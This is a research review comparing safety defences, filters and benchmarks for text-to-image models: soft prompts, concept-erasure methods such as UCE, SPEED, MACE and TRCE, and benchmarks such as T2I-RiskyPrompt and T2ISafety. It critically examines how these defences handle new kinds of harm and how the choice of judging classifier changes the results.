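Whether a safeguard blocks a harm it was not built for seems to depend on how the harm is new. The harm may resemble one the safeguard already covers, as self-harm resembles violence. It may come from a combination of things that are harmless on their own. Or it may appear in another medium, such as writing inside the picture. So far, broad safeguards have worked fairly well against harms that resemble familiar ones and badly against combinations and written words.

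### Self-harm without self-harm training

In Park and colleagues' geometric analysis, an unsafe subspace fitted to six harms covered the seventh much less well, which is some reason for pessimism even about harms that resemble the ones a safeguard was built for. But a trained safeguard can do better than a fixed subspace. Yuan and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 by comparing PromptGuard's original four soft prompts with the fifth, for self-harm.

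| Soft prompts attached | Harmful rate, self-harm prompts (%) | CLIP score, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.50 | 26.52 |
| Self-harm only | 23.50 | 26.17 |
| Original four | 14.50 | 25.96 |
| All five | 10.33 | 25.68 |

The original four soft prompts removed about two-thirds of the harmful pictures without any training on self-harm. The soft prompt trained for self-harm removed just under half, and using all five worked best.

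This is good evidence that a broad set can cover a new harm, but weaker evidence against dedicated training, because the experiment compares four trained vectors with one. If the four worked independently and equally well, and together left 33% of the harmful pictures, each would leave 76% alone. The self-harm soft prompt left 53% alone, so it was probably stronger than a typical member of the set. Training settings also matter, since changing only the loss weight λ moved the harmful rate of a soft prompt for sexual content between 3.5% and 38.5%.

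The benefit of adding the fifth soft prompt is also uncertain. The 14.50% figure probably comes from about 200 images, so a four-point difference could be due to chance. The nine-point gap between the original four and the dedicated soft prompt is more likely to be real.

Overlap between the categories is the most plausible explanation for the result. Yuan and colleagues follow the World Health Organization in treating self-harm as violence against oneself, and their disturbing category includes gruesome imagery. A soft prompt that suppresses blood and weapons will therefore suppress many pictures of self-harm. If the original four soft prompts and the fifth worked independently, the combined rate would be about 7.7%. The measured rate was 10.33%, which suggests that they remove some of the same pictures. Testing the violent and disturbing soft prompts separately on self-harm would show whether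 this explanation is right, but the published results don't include that test.

The image classifier may make the overlap look larger than it is. Yuan and colleagues used the Multi-headed Safety Classifier, which has no self-harm category. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists the classifier's scores on hateful, violent, sexual, shocking and political images but none on self-harm. The classifier presumably flags a self-harm picture only if it also looks violent or disturbing, and two of the original soft prompts were trained to suppress such content. The classifier could therefore count a bloodless self-harm scene as safe in every row of the table.

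Jing and colleagues used the same classifier to test PromptGuard and their own PromptSafe on five I2P categories that neither was trained on: self-harm, shocking content, hate, illegal activity and harassment. The rate of harmful images was 14.5% without a safeguard, 4.5% with PromptGuard and 2.0% with PromptSafe. These rates pool the five categories, and shocking content closely resembles the disturbing content in the training data, so they don't show whether either safeguard helped with illegal activity, which probably has less in common with the trained categories.

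Filters show a similar difference between narrow and broad training. *SafeVision* (2025) reports that five existing classifiers, including the nudity detector NudeNet, two weapon detectors and the Multi-headed classifier, had an accuracy of 0.000 on images of hanging. Q16, which has a broader scope, scored 0.765 on these images but only 0.065 on pornographic images, where a dedicated detector scored 0.852. The exact zeros suggest that a filter got no credit for flagging an image under the wrong category, but the category wouldn't matter to a service that only needs to block the image.

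### Harm from two harmless things

A picture that combines two harmless things, such as a car and a bottle of wine, can suggest something harmful, such as drink-driving. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TwoHamsters, a benchmark built from 51 such pairs. A language model proposed pairs while role-playing people of different ages, faiths and occupations, and experts chose which to keep. The pairs fall into six categories: hate, violence, restricted goods and activities, societal harm, sexual content and harassment.

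A second language model wrote the prompts. Automatic filtering and three human annotators cut about 100,000 candidates to 5,851 prompts that combine two concepts and 11,702 that contain only one. Image-editing requests and harmless combinations bring the total to 20,073.

A picture counts as harmful only if both of the prompt's concepts appear in it and an automatic evaluator judges the result unsafe. This separates safe behaviour from a failure to draw what the prompt asked for. Stable Diffusion 1.4 had a harmful rate of 41.5%, compared with 98.4% for FLUX.1, but most of the older model's apparent safety came from its inability to follow the prompt. It drew both concepts in only 48.6% of its pictures, and 85% of those were harmful. FLUX.1 drew both concepts 99.4% of the time. Hosted models are vulnerable too. OpenAI's GPT-image-2, tested through its public interface, had a harmful rate of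 84% on text prompts.

These rates probably overstate the danger. Zhang and colleagues kept a prompt only if FLUX.1's picture matched the intended concepts, which helps explain why FLUX.1 scored so high. They also trained the evaluator on TwoHamsters. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.83 on that benchmark but only 0.49 on a different set of combinations. Some of the pairs are also very broad, such as a sandstorm and a city, or a child and a clown. Even a picture of a bottle of wine in a car may be harmless, because someone could be taking it home from a shop. TwoHamsters is more useful for testing which safeguards detect these combinations than for estimating how often models cause harm.

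Zhang and colleagues tested seven filters and one pairing of filters on FLUX.1's output. They report precision above 96% for nearly all of them, but harmful pictures outnumbered harmless ones by more than ten to one, so a filter could flag many of the harmless pictures and still have high precision. The last column below instead gives the share of harmless pictures that each filter flagged, calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

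| Filter | What it checks | Harmful cases caught (%) | Harmless cases flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's own filter | Image | 0.0 | 0 |
| Multi-headed classifier | Image | 21.5 | About 1 |
| LlavaGuard | Image | 46.9 | About 1 |
| Q16 | Image | 52.9 | About 1 |
| NSFW-T | Prompt | 83.1 | About 35 |
| NSFW-T and Q16 together | Both | 92.1 | About 35 |

The image filters missed about half or more of the harmful pictures. The prompt filter NSFW-T caught far more, but it also flagged about a third of the harmless cases. The wording of the prompts may have helped it, because the researchers told the prompt-writing model to bring out the harmful meaning instead of just naming the two concepts. Prompts that only name the concepts might get past it more easily.

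Training a filter on combinations of concepts helps, but less so when it meets combinations it wasn't trained on. The Multi-headed classifier's recall rose from 21.5% to 90.6% when the training and test data shared the same pairs, but only to 68.3% when the test pairs were new. On the new pairs, its recall and F1 score imply that only about half of the pictures it flagged were harmful. Even the test on new pairs may be a little easy, since some concepts, such as wine bottles, appear in several pairs.

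Concept erasure did worse. The researchers tested nine methods, including simple negative prompts, on SDXL, using the ten concept pairs with the most prompts. The unmodified model avoided a harmful picture on 22.8% of prompts, and the best method, KSCU, raised this to 44.6%. Most of the improvement came from drawing both concepts less often (61.0% of the time, down from 81.3%). When both appeared, KSCU's picture was safe only 13.1% of the time, compared with 6.2% for the unmodified model. KSCU also reduced the share of unrelated concept pairs that the model drew correctly, from 88.5% to 71.4%. COGFD, a method designed specifically to erase combinations, preserved slightly more of the unrelated pairs but avoided harm on only 37.6% of prompts.

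These results are unsurprising, because cars and wine bottles are harmless on their own, and a model that couldn't draw either would be much less useful. A safeguard against this kind of harm has to assess the relation between the objects, and covering more categories of harmful object won't achieve that.

### Offensive words inside the picture

Newer image models can write legible text, so they can put a slur on a mug or a neon sign in an otherwise innocent picture. Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues (2025) found in *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* that filters for visual content mostly miss such text. Across four models, the Multi-headed classifier flagged 6% to 16% of pictures made from prompts with offensive words, and Stable Diffusion's filter flagged 27% to 46%.

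Software that reads the text in the image and passes it to a toxicity classifier did better, catching 91% for FLUX.1 but only 50% for SDXL. Small spelling errors can defeat this check even when a person recognises the word, so it works best on models that spell well.

A safeguard can check the prompt instead, but anyone who runs an open model can skip the check, and some words are offensive only in a certain visual setting. The toxicity classifier Detoxify flagged every offensive word in the prompts, but the researchers had used Detoxify to choose the words, so this is little evidence that it would catch others.

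Kumar and colleagues therefore looked for a way to change the model itself. Their benchmark, ToxicBench, combines 218 prompt templates, such as one about a panda holding a sign, with 437 offensive words, each paired with a harmless word of related meaning. They reserved 100 of the pairs for testing.

The main measure is edit distance, the fewest letters one must add, delete or replace to turn the closest match in the picture into the requested word. If the model writes "puzle" for "puzzle", the distance is 1. A good defence increases the distance for offensive words and leaves it unchanged for harmless ones.

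| Defence | Model | Increase, harmless words | Increase, offensive words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 2.10 | 3.30 |
| AURA | Stable Diffusion 3 | 2.20 | 2.56 |
| Safe-CLIP | Stable Diffusion 3 | 2.65 | 2.87 |
| Kumar and colleagues' method | Stable Diffusion 3 | 4.80 | 6.90 |
| Kumar and colleagues' method | DeepFloyd IF | 3.54 | 4.78 |
| Kumar and colleagues' method | SDXL | 4.63 | 5.71 |

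AURA, which weakens neurons associated with toxic language, and Safe-CLIP, a retrained encoder, made the model worse at spelling in general, affecting harmless words almost as much as offensive ones. The concept-erasure method ESD appeared more selective, but that result means little because it was tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which could barely write legible words to begin with.

The proposed remedy retrains only the few attention layers that draw text. For each offensive prompt, the researchers generate a picture, then use an editing method to produce a nearly identical one with the harmless word in place of the offensive one. They add noise to the offensive picture and train the model to recover the harmless version, even though the prompt still contains the offensive word. In simplified form, the loss is

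L = ‖w(t) · (prediction − harmless picture)‖²

where w(t) gives more weight to the denoising steps in which the writing becomes clear. Confining the training to the text-drawing layers turned out to be essential. When the researchers applied it to all of the corresponding attention layers in Stable Diffusion 3, the distance for offensive words rose by only 0.49 instead of 6.90.

The method is more selective than AURA or Safe-CLIP, and it works on offensive words that were not in the training data, but it damages harmless words more than either of them does. In a user study, participants' recognition fell from 78.67% to 26.56% for offensive words and from 83.43% to 55.40% for harmless ones. Few designers would accept a model that garbles so many ordinary signs and labels, although Kumar and colleagues describe harmless text as relatively readable after the change.

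Retraining the text-drawing layers on slurs also wouldn't stop every harm that depends on writing, because harmful text such as a forged government memo may contain no offensive words.

### Describing a new harm instead of retraining

When a new harm appears, a developer can describe it to a filter that applies written rules, such as OpenAI's Safety Reasoner. *SafeVision* presents another such filter, which needs only a definition of the new category and a few text examples. On eight categories outside its training set, including gambling, alcohol and cults, the filter performed about as well as GPT-4o and much better than LlavaGuard and Llama Guard 3. Some of these categories were not entirely new to it. For example, "guns" is close to the weapons it already detected well. A smaller version of the filter tended to revert to its original categories regardless of the new definition.

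Safety training can make a model worse at following new rules. Piao and colleagues took 62 unsafe images, edited each one to remove the offending detail, and labelled both versions under five policies, ranging from one that permits everything in the set to one that prohibits even a kiss. QwenGuard-7B, a safety model trained under one policy, scored 84.6 on the benchmark that matches its training but averaged only 32.8 across the five policies. The general-purpose model Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 48.7 without any such training. Piao and colleagues' best version, trained with the policy text in each example, reached only 49.4. The extreme policies are artificial, but QwenGuard also did worse than the general-purpose model on the two that reflect ordinary social norms.

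Written rules might suit harmful combinations especially well, because a rule such as "no drinking while driving" covers a wine bottle, a beer can and a hip flask without anyone having to list the pairs. Neither paper tests its filter on TwoHamsters, so it is unknown how well this would work. Someone would still have to notice the harm before writing the rule.

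## Benchmarks that compare many defences across harms

Most of the results so far come from papers that introduce a safeguard and test it against rivals and prompts that its developers chose. A benchmark can compare defences more fairly because it runs many of them on the same model with the same prompts. T2I-RiskyPrompt, from Zhang and colleagues, covers nine defences and includes copyrighted characters and politicians as well as the usual offensive content.

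### How T2I-RiskyPrompt selects prompts

Zhang and colleagues started with 12,251 prompts. They took the prompts on pornography, violence and disturbing content from existing collections, and had GPT-4o write new ones on illegal activity and copyright. GPT-4o based the copyright prompts on pictures of 203 Disney and Pokémon characters and the logos of 200 companies. It then rewrote the prompts to make the harm clearer, but refused to rewrite the pornographic ones, so the researchers fine-tuned a Llama 3 model to do that. They then generated four pictures from each prompt, using Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, and discarded prompts whose pictures did not show the intended harm. This left 6,432 prompts in 14 subcategories.

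The last step makes the prompts reliable, but it also biases comparisons between models because the benchmark includes only prompts that worked on Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX.1. The table shows results for eight open models without added safeguards.

| Harmful rate (%) | Explicit pornography | Weapons and conflict | Logos | Political figures | Average of all 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 97.6 | 84.6 | 73.7 | 91.4 | 79.0 |
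| PixArt-α | 20.8 | 92.8 | 52.9 | 83.3 | 77.4 |
| SDXL | 70.7 | 83.0 | 82.2 | 92.0 | 82.0 |
| FLUX.1 | 95.5 | 93.6 | 96.5 | 92.4 | 88.9 |
| CogView4 | 76.0 | 95.0 | 97.0 | 95.0 | 88.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 83.4 | 95.0 | 98.2 | 96.5 | 92.3 |
| Janus Pro | 97.4 | 96.5 | 90.5 | 82.6 | 88.8 |
| HiDream | 78.1 | 97.1 | 96.8 | 94.5 | 90.3 |

PixArt-α rarely produced explicit pornography, but it did worse than Stable Diffusion 1.4 on weapons, blood and terrifying content. SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 also produced less explicit pornography than version 1.4 but did not improve similarly on other harms. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers concentrate on pornography and neglect other harms. They suspect that PixArt-α's weights contain a deliberate constraint, because its pictures often contradict explicit prompts. Filtering pornography out of the training data could have the same effect,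 since Friedrich and colleagues found that nudity depends on unsafe training images much more than hate or self-harm does. FLUX.1 and Janus Pro show no sign of such a constraint or filtering.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that more capable models are riskier, but results in their supplement give reason to doubt this. They ran six prompt collections through all eight models and judged the images with the same two classifiers. FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 had lower harmful rates than Stable Diffusion 1.4 on all five older collections. On I2P, for example, the rates were 23.1% for FLUX.1, 32.1% for Stable Diffusion 3 and 33.6% for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The first two models had higher rates only on T2I-RiskyPrompt, where the selection of prompts biases the results against them. That collection's clearer wording may also raise their rates, because capable models follow clear instructions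 better and many older prompts are garbled. Friedrich and colleagues' study of 17 models is better evidence that harmful output has risen over time.

### UCE and SPEED: calculating new weights

Four of the nine defences illustrate the main ways to erase many concepts from a model. Two, UCE and SPEED, change how the image network processes the prompt, and neither needs training.

In each cross-attention layer, one matrix turns a word's text vector into a key, which determines where in the picture the word acts. A second matrix turns it into a value, which determines what the word adds there. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, change only these matrices. For each one, their method, UCE, finds the new matrix W that minimises

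Σ ‖Wcᵢ − W₀cᵢ*‖² + Σ ‖Wcⱼ − W₀cⱼ‖²

Here W₀ is the original matrix. The first sum runs over the concepts to erase, where cᵢ is the concept's text vector and cᵢ* is the vector of its replacement. The replacement can be "art" for an artist's name, and is an empty prompt for "nudity". The second sum runs over the concepts to preserve. A formula gives the best W directly, so the edit takes less than a minute.

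The two sums can conflict. Suppose text vectors had one dimension, W₀ were 1, the erased concept's vector were 1, the preserved concept's were 0.5, and the replacement were 0. UCE would then minimise W² + (0.5W − 0.5)², which gives W = 0.2. Both concepts would keep a fifth of their strength, although the first should be removed and the second left unchanged. Real text vectors have hundreds of dimensions, so two concepts conflict only as far as their vectors overlap, but conflicts add up as the list of concepts grows.

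Gandikota and colleagues erased some artists' styles from Stable Diffusion while preserving others. The CLIP score on ordinary captions barely changed when they erased 50 artists, from 31.32 to 31.22, but it fell to 30.08 with 100 artists and 21.06 with 500. They also made a single edit that erased styles, balanced the gender of people shown in various professions and suppressed nudity. This edit reduced nudity by 58%, compared with 49% for an edit aimed at nudity alone. One edit can therefore serve unrelated goals, although both reductions in nudity are modest.

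*SPEED* (Ouxiang Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps UCE's first sum but turns the second into a strict rule. It requires Δcⱼ = 0 for every preserved concept, where Δ is the change to the matrix, so the keys and values for those concepts do not change. The changes that satisfy this rule form the null space of the preserved vectors. With 768-dimensional text vectors, preserving 700 independent concepts would leave only 68 dimensions for erasing. SPEED therefore preserves only the concepts that the erasure would disturb more than average, along with slight variations on them.

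In the researchers' own test, SPEED erased 100 celebrities in five seconds. A celebrity detector's accuracy on them fell from 90% to 6%, while its accuracy on 100 other celebrities fell only from 90% to 86%. UCE removed the same 100 people completely, but accuracy on the others dropped to 21%.

UCE's side effects vary greatly between papers. Erasing 50 artists barely changed the CLIP score in Gandikota and colleagues' test, but erasing 50 celebrities reduced it from 26.53 to 13.45 in the SPEED paper. The most likely reason is the choice of concepts to preserve, since Gandikota and colleagues preserved the rest of a list of 1,000 artists.

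### MACE and TRCE: erasing by training

*MACE* (2024) trains a separate LoRA adapter for each concept and then merges the adapters. A simple weighted sum makes them interfere with one another, so MACE instead solves for the merged matrix W′ that minimises

Σ ‖W′e − (W₀ + ΔWᵢ)e‖² + λ Σ ‖W′p − W₀p‖²

where ΔWᵢ is the adapter for concept i, e stands for the text vectors of words that appear with that concept, p stands for the vectors to preserve, and λ sets the balance. The merged matrix should treat each concept's words as that concept's adapter would and treat other words as the original model would. AlignGuard, by contrast, copies each neuron of its merged adapter from a single expert.

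*TRCE* (2025) works in two stages, first on the text side and then on the image side. The second stage uses contrastive learning to retrain the early denoising predictions toward safe pictures and away from unsafe ones. This should give some protection even if harmful wording gets through the text stage.

### Nine defences on Stable Diffusion 1.4

Zhang and colleagues set up each defence three times, once for four offensive harms together, once for copyright and once for politics, so no single version had to cover all three groups.

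They also narrowed the categories they tested, reasoning that existing methods target harms with obvious visual elements. According to the supplement, "copyright" here means cartoon characters, "political" means political figures, "pornography" means explicit pornography and "disturbing" means terrifying content. Violence includes both its subcategories, and illegal activity consists of drug crimes and theft. The results therefore don't cover logos, political metaphors or suggestive pictures.

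| Harmful rate (%) | Pornography | Violence | Disturbing | Illegal | Cartoon characters | Political figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 97.6 | 74.2 | 85.2 | 73.7 | 82.6 | 91.4 |
| Negative prompt | 85.9 | 24.5 | 48.6 | 39.4 | 56.7 | 66.2 |
| SLD | 87.4 | 17.9 | 39.1 | 32.2 | 64.6 | 64.4 |
| SAFREE | 87.9 | 23.2 | 47.0 | 34.1 | 54.5 | 67.1 |
| UCE | 61.8 | 37.5 | 73.0 | 43.9 | 54.5 | 23.9 |
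| RECE | 39.9 | 20.0 | 51.3 | 29.4 | – | – |
| SPEED | 67.0 | 36.4 | 79.9 | 51.1 | 85.4 | 20.1 |
| AlignGuard | 46.0 | 18.1 | 30.4 | 31.7 | – | – |
| MACE | 19.0 | 1.1 | 9.6 | 15.3 | 28.1 | 0.5 |
| TRCE | 3.2 | 11.4 | 29.9 | 40.1 | 15.7 | 5.9 |

(A dash means that the process broke down and left an unusable model. RECE is another method that calculates new attention weights.)

Each setup also changed ordinary pictures. Zhang and colleagues measured this with 3,000 everyday captions, on which the unmodified model's CLIP score was 30.97.

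| | FID, offensive | FID, characters | FID, politicians | CLIP, offensive | CLIP, characters | CLIP, politicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative prompt | 15.82 | 14.51 | 14.44 | 29.83 | 30.09 | 30.04 |
| SLD | 14.90 | 13.14 | 14.70 | 29.99 | 30.34 | 30.10 |
| SAFREE | 17.58 | 15.21 | 15.45 | 29.99 | 30.16 | 30.15 |
| UCE | 16.60 | 50.17 | 29.60 | 29.65 | 27.36 | 28.52 |
| RECE | 23.05 | – | – | 28.35 | – | – |
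| SPEED | 21.81 | 18.09 | 11.17 | 29.75 | 30.52 | 31.01 |
| AlignGuard | 15.82 | – | – | 30.00 | – | – |
| MACE | 36.52 | 41.94 | 31.14 | 25.08 | 23.91 | 25.66 |
| TRCE | 12.11 | 22.54 | 11.10 | 30.48 | 30.40 | 30.84 |

TRCE had the lowest harmful rate for pornography and cartoon characters, and MACE had the lowest for the other four harms. But MACE's CLIP score fell by five to seven points, which suggests that it often failed to draw what the caption described. This failure may also explain some of its low harmful rates, because a picture counts as safe if the harmful element is missing, even if the rest of the picture is wrong.

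TRCE is an exception to Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that stronger protection usually means worse pictures, since it changed the CLIP score by less than one point in every setup. However, four of the six people who built the benchmark also developed TRCE, so they knew especially well how to set it up. TRCE and AlignGuard may also have had an advantage on the offensive harms, because Zhang and colleagues used the developers' finished models for these two methods, while the other seven relied on a list of ten keywords per harm.

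Negative prompts, SLD and SAFREE each cut violence by at least two-thirds, but more than 85% of the pornographic prompts still produced harmful images. Xiang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they gave SLD and SAFREE keywords for every harm at once. T2I-RiskyPrompt supports their finding with different prompts and keywords, and extends it to negative prompts. Its results can't show how much of the weakness against pornography comes from combining the harms, because Zhang and colleagues did not run these defences on pornography alone.

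### Fifty names for two hundred characters

SPEED reduced the harmful rate for political figures from 91.4% to 20.1% with no loss in CLIP score, but it left the rate for cartoon characters slightly higher than before. Zhang and colleagues say copyright is generally difficult because every character looks different and appears in many forms. Differences in the setup are a simpler explanation for at least part of this difficulty.

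Zhang and colleagues gave the defences 50 keywords for copyright and 50 for politics, about a quarter of the roughly 200 names that their keyword filter needed for each group. The political prompts concentrate on a few people. Donald Trump accounts for 9.6% of them, Vladimir Putin for 5.9% and Joe Biden for 3.5%. But the most common cartoon characters account for only about 1% each, so 50 names can cover at most about half of the character prompts. A defence that erased those 50 characters and changed nothing else would still have a harmful rate of about 42%.

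MACE and TRCE went well below 42%, so they must also have suppressed characters that were not on the list. This helps a company worried about copyright, but it may also damage images of original cartoon characters that infringe nobody's rights. TRCE's FID was twice as high in the copyright setup as in the political one, which is consistent with extra damage.

SPEED is designed to erase a chosen concept without affecting similar ones, for example to erase Snoopy but not Hello Kitty. In the SPEED paper's own tests, it did this better than UCE or MACE. On T2I-RiskyPrompt, this precision would leave the roughly 150 unlisted characters intact. But SPEED should still have removed the listed characters, and the harmful rate did not fall at all.

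The prompts may explain this. SPEED's evaluation used templates built around a character's name and judged erasure mainly by CLIP score, which fell from 28.51 to 23.50 for Snoopy. Prompts in T2I-RiskyPrompt often describe the character as well, such as one that calls Elsa "a blonde queen with icy powers". He and colleagues showed that a description can be enough to produce a character even without the name. A politician's face is harder to describe, so erasing the name probably removes much more of the information needed to generate it.

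Because the political category includes official portraits, the table also rewards a defence for blocking legitimate pictures of politicians.

### Do the harms need different defences?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that different categories require different strategies and that developers should combine complementary defences. They recommend TRCE for pornography, because pornographic pictures look alike, and methods that merge several experts for offensive harms, which are more varied. They also recommend TRCE for copyright and SPEED for politics.

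Some rankings change sharply between harms. TRCE ranked first on pornography but seventh of nine on illegal activity, perhaps because Zhang and colleagues used its finished model without retraining it to remove theft and drug crimes. SPEED and UCE were far better on politicians than on terrifying content. A developer who chose a defence from its result on one harm could end up with one that works poorly on others.

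The recommendation of SPEED for politics is hard to justify, because only 5.9% of political prompts still produced harmful images with TRCE, compared with 20.1% with SPEED, and image quality was almost the same. If image quality didn't matter, MACE would be the best or second-best choice for all six harms. The table is therefore stronger evidence that defences differ in effectiveness than that each harm needs its own kind of defence.

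Zhang and colleagues also made each defence cover the four offensive harms together and did not test a separate version for each harm. They tried a combination of filters, but no combination of the nine internal defences, so it is unknown whether adding MACE to TRCE, for example, would improve protection or just damage more pictures.

Kil and colleagues provide some evidence that combining different kinds of information improves a safeguard. Their guidance method checks both the text and the developing image for harm. Without the image check, it performed poorly on self-harm and hate, where prompts often contain no explicit keyword. Without the text check, it did worse on illegal activity and harassment, where the image alone may not reveal the harm. TRCE, which had strong results, also acts on both the text and the image, although Zhang and colleagues did not test its two stages separately.

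Another gap is the shortage of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *InGuard* criticises most existing benchmarks for containing only risky prompts and for recording the type of harm but not its severity. T2I-RiskyPrompt has the same limitation, and its everyday captions include few borderline requests.

### Other benchmarks give different rankings

T2ISafety, from Lijun Li and colleagues, provides a partial check. Of its 2,669 test prompts, 1,787 concern six kinds of offensive content. The prompts come from large public collections, and many were written by real users. The researchers did not require the prompts to produce harmful images on any particular model. They tested four defences, including the concept-erasure method ESD, on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table shows harmful rates, converted from the safety rates they reported.

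| Harmful rate (%) | Sexual | Hate | Humiliation | Violence | Illegal | Disturbing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 60.9 | 45.7 | 46.8 | 57.2 | 21.4 | 52.1 | 47.3 |
| ESD | 27.3 | 31.9 | 39.1 | 54.2 | 20.0 | 42.2 | 35.8 |
| SLD | 18.1 | 35.2 | 35.1 | 44.1 | 18.7 | 36.5 | 31.3 |
| UCE | 22.9 | 29.5 | 36.5 | 32.7 | 18.0 | 34.1 | 28.9 |
| MACE | 10.1 | 19.8 | 17.1 | 23.9 | 17.7 | 31.8 | 20.1 |

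MACE was again the strongest defence, this time on every harm. The comparison includes no measure of image quality for the defended models, so it doesn't show whether MACE damaged ordinary pictures as much as it did in Zhang and colleagues' test.

T2ISafety's results for SLD are nearly the reverse of T2I-RiskyPrompt's. In T2ISafety, SLD removed 70% of harmful sexual images but only 23% of violent ones. In T2I-RiskyPrompt, it reduced pornography by 10% and violence by 76%. Much of the difference on sexual images probably comes from the wording of the prompts, because SLD handles hints of nudity better than explicit descriptions. T2I-RiskyPrompt also counts a prompt as harmful if either of two images is harmful, which makes any partial defence look weaker. Neither explains why SLD did better on violence in T2I-RiskyPrompt. The benchmarks' different keywords and definitions of violence may matter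 more for that result.

The two benchmarks also rank models differently. SDXL was the safest of T2ISafety's 15 models on offensive content, with 82.6% safe pictures, compared with 56.8% for Stable Diffusion 1.4. In T2I-RiskyPrompt, SDXL was slightly riskier than version 1.4. PixArt-α, which did comparatively well on explicit pornography, was among the least safe models in T2ISafety, and Li and colleagues mention its sexual content. Different definitions of sexual content could explain this. In Zhang and colleagues' test, PixArt-α's harmful rate was 59.5% for suggestive prompts, almost three times its rate for explicit ones. A benchmark with milder prompts or a stricter standard would rank it much lower.

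T2ISafety also provides little evidence that newer models are consistently riskier or safer. On the offensive prompts, only 51.1% of pictures from SDXL-Turbo, a faster version of SDXL, were safe. Stable Diffusion 3 did slightly better than version 1.4 on those prompts but worse on privacy, which includes public figures, identity documents and intellectual property. Only 34.0% of its pictures in the privacy category were safe, compared with 47.7% for version 1.4.

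*Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) compares 13 methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The text-based methods all received the same 14 keywords, which range from nudity to weapons and exposed bone. Methods that intervene during generation, such as SLD, did better overall than those that retrain the weights. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that fine-tuned defences are better suited to several offensive harms.

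Pornography accounts for much of the advantage that Zhang and colleagues found for trained methods over SLD. Across their other three offensive harms, the average harmful rate was 29.7% with SLD, 27.1% with TRCE and 26.7% with AlignGuard. Only MACE had a much lower rate, at 8.7%, and it had the worst image quality. A benchmark with fewer explicit sexual prompts could easily rank SLD above some of the trained methods. For a developer, the mix of requests that its users send matters more than an average across a benchmark's categories.

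### Do the results carry over to newer models?

All of these comparisons use Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, and some of the defences don't transfer easily to other models. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) explains that MACE can't be used with autoregressive models, which build a picture one piece at a time, because it depends on the denoising schedule of diffusion models. Janus Pro, an autoregressive model, was the riskiest of the eight models on explicit and suggestive prompts combined. UCE can work on any architecture with suitable cross-attention layers, but it was much weaker than MACE in both benchmarks.

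Diffusion transformers, the type of network in FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3, are less of an obstacle. *Mosaic* (2026) adapts MACE to one such transformer by applying MACE's merging formula to its linear layers. *SPEED* adapts its own method to Stable Diffusion 3, but supports this with example pictures instead of rates of harmful images.

Recent benchmarks concentrate on the models themselves. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compares two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 with five multimodal language models, including Janus Pro, on sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful and political content. The researchers switched off all external safety mechanisms to measure what the models produce on their own. *UniSAFE* (2026) covers seven tasks for models that handle both text and images. It includes a category for forgery and manipulation, which most older benchmarks lack. *FVH-Bench* (2026)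 extends beyond overtly harmful imagery.

*What Concepts Lie Within?* (2026) tests a defence on a newer model, FLUX.1, with 1,000 T2I-RiskyPrompt prompts about blood, horror, weapons and drugs. The method stores a separate internal pattern for each of these four harms and uses a fifth, on its own, for sexual content. The setup is therefore category-specific, and the paper does not test whether all five patterns work together. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' measure, the paper's "risk rate" divides the number of harmful pictures produced with the defence by the number produced without it. A rate of 20% would mean that the defence had removed four-fifths of the harmful pictures, even if many prompts could still produce one.

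## How the choice of classifier and quality score changes the results

Two studies of the same pictures can reach opposite conclusions if they use different classifiers. Yuan and colleagues scored every defence in their PromptGuard comparison with both the Multi-headed Safety Classifier and LlavaGuard, and the political results show how much the choice of classifier can matter.

| Harmful rate, political prompts (%) | Multi-headed classifier | LlavaGuard |
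|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 36.17 | 21.83 |
| SLD, Max | 37.33 | 8.00 |
| UCE | 29.83 | 19.83 |
| PromptGuard | 12.17 | 7.23 |

SLD at its strongest setting was slightly worse than no defence according to the multi-headed classifier, but it removed 63% of the harmful pictures according to LlavaGuard. If each figure comes from 600 pictures, as the percentages suggest, the two classifiers disagreed on at least 176 of SLD's pictures.

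The test prompts probably explain the difference. I2P has no political category, so Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4o re-sort its prompts, with one class called "Political/Hateful". SLD's keyword list includes hate and violence but not politics, so it may have removed the hateful or violent part of a scene and left the politician. LlavaGuard could then be right to rate the image safe, and a classifier trained to recognise political images could also be right to flag it.

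Yuan and colleagues conclude that the existing defences all handle political content poorly. For SLD, this conclusion holds only if the multi-headed classifier is more accurate than LlavaGuard. With LlavaGuard, SLD almost matched PromptGuard, although it lowered the CLIP score on harmless prompts more (to 24.31, compared with 25.96 for PromptGuard). The two classifiers also give different harmful rates for UCE's sexual images (1.83% and 11.33%). Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the classifiers' blind spots could affect their results, and they did no large-scale human evaluation because of the toxic content.

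### What the common judges detect

NudeNet comes in two forms, the body-part detector and a classifier that labels the whole picture as explicit or not. Neither is meant to recognise violence, hate or politics.

Q16 targets a much broader range of harmful images. Its developers trained it on 2,941 images rated for how morally good or bad they look. It uses CLIP to turn an image into a vector, then compares that vector with two trained vectors, one for "positive" and one for "negative". This works for many kinds of harm but poorly for pornography. Zhang and colleagues, who built T2I-RiskyPrompt, found that Q16 caught 94.8% of terrifying images but only 10.5% of explicit pornography.

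The multi-headed classifier also starts from CLIP's image vector, but it has five outputs, for sexual, violent, shocking, hateful and political content. Its developers trained it on just 800 AI-generated images. Vision-language judges such as LlavaGuard and GPT-4V take a written instruction along with the image, so a researcher can change the definition of harm without retraining them.

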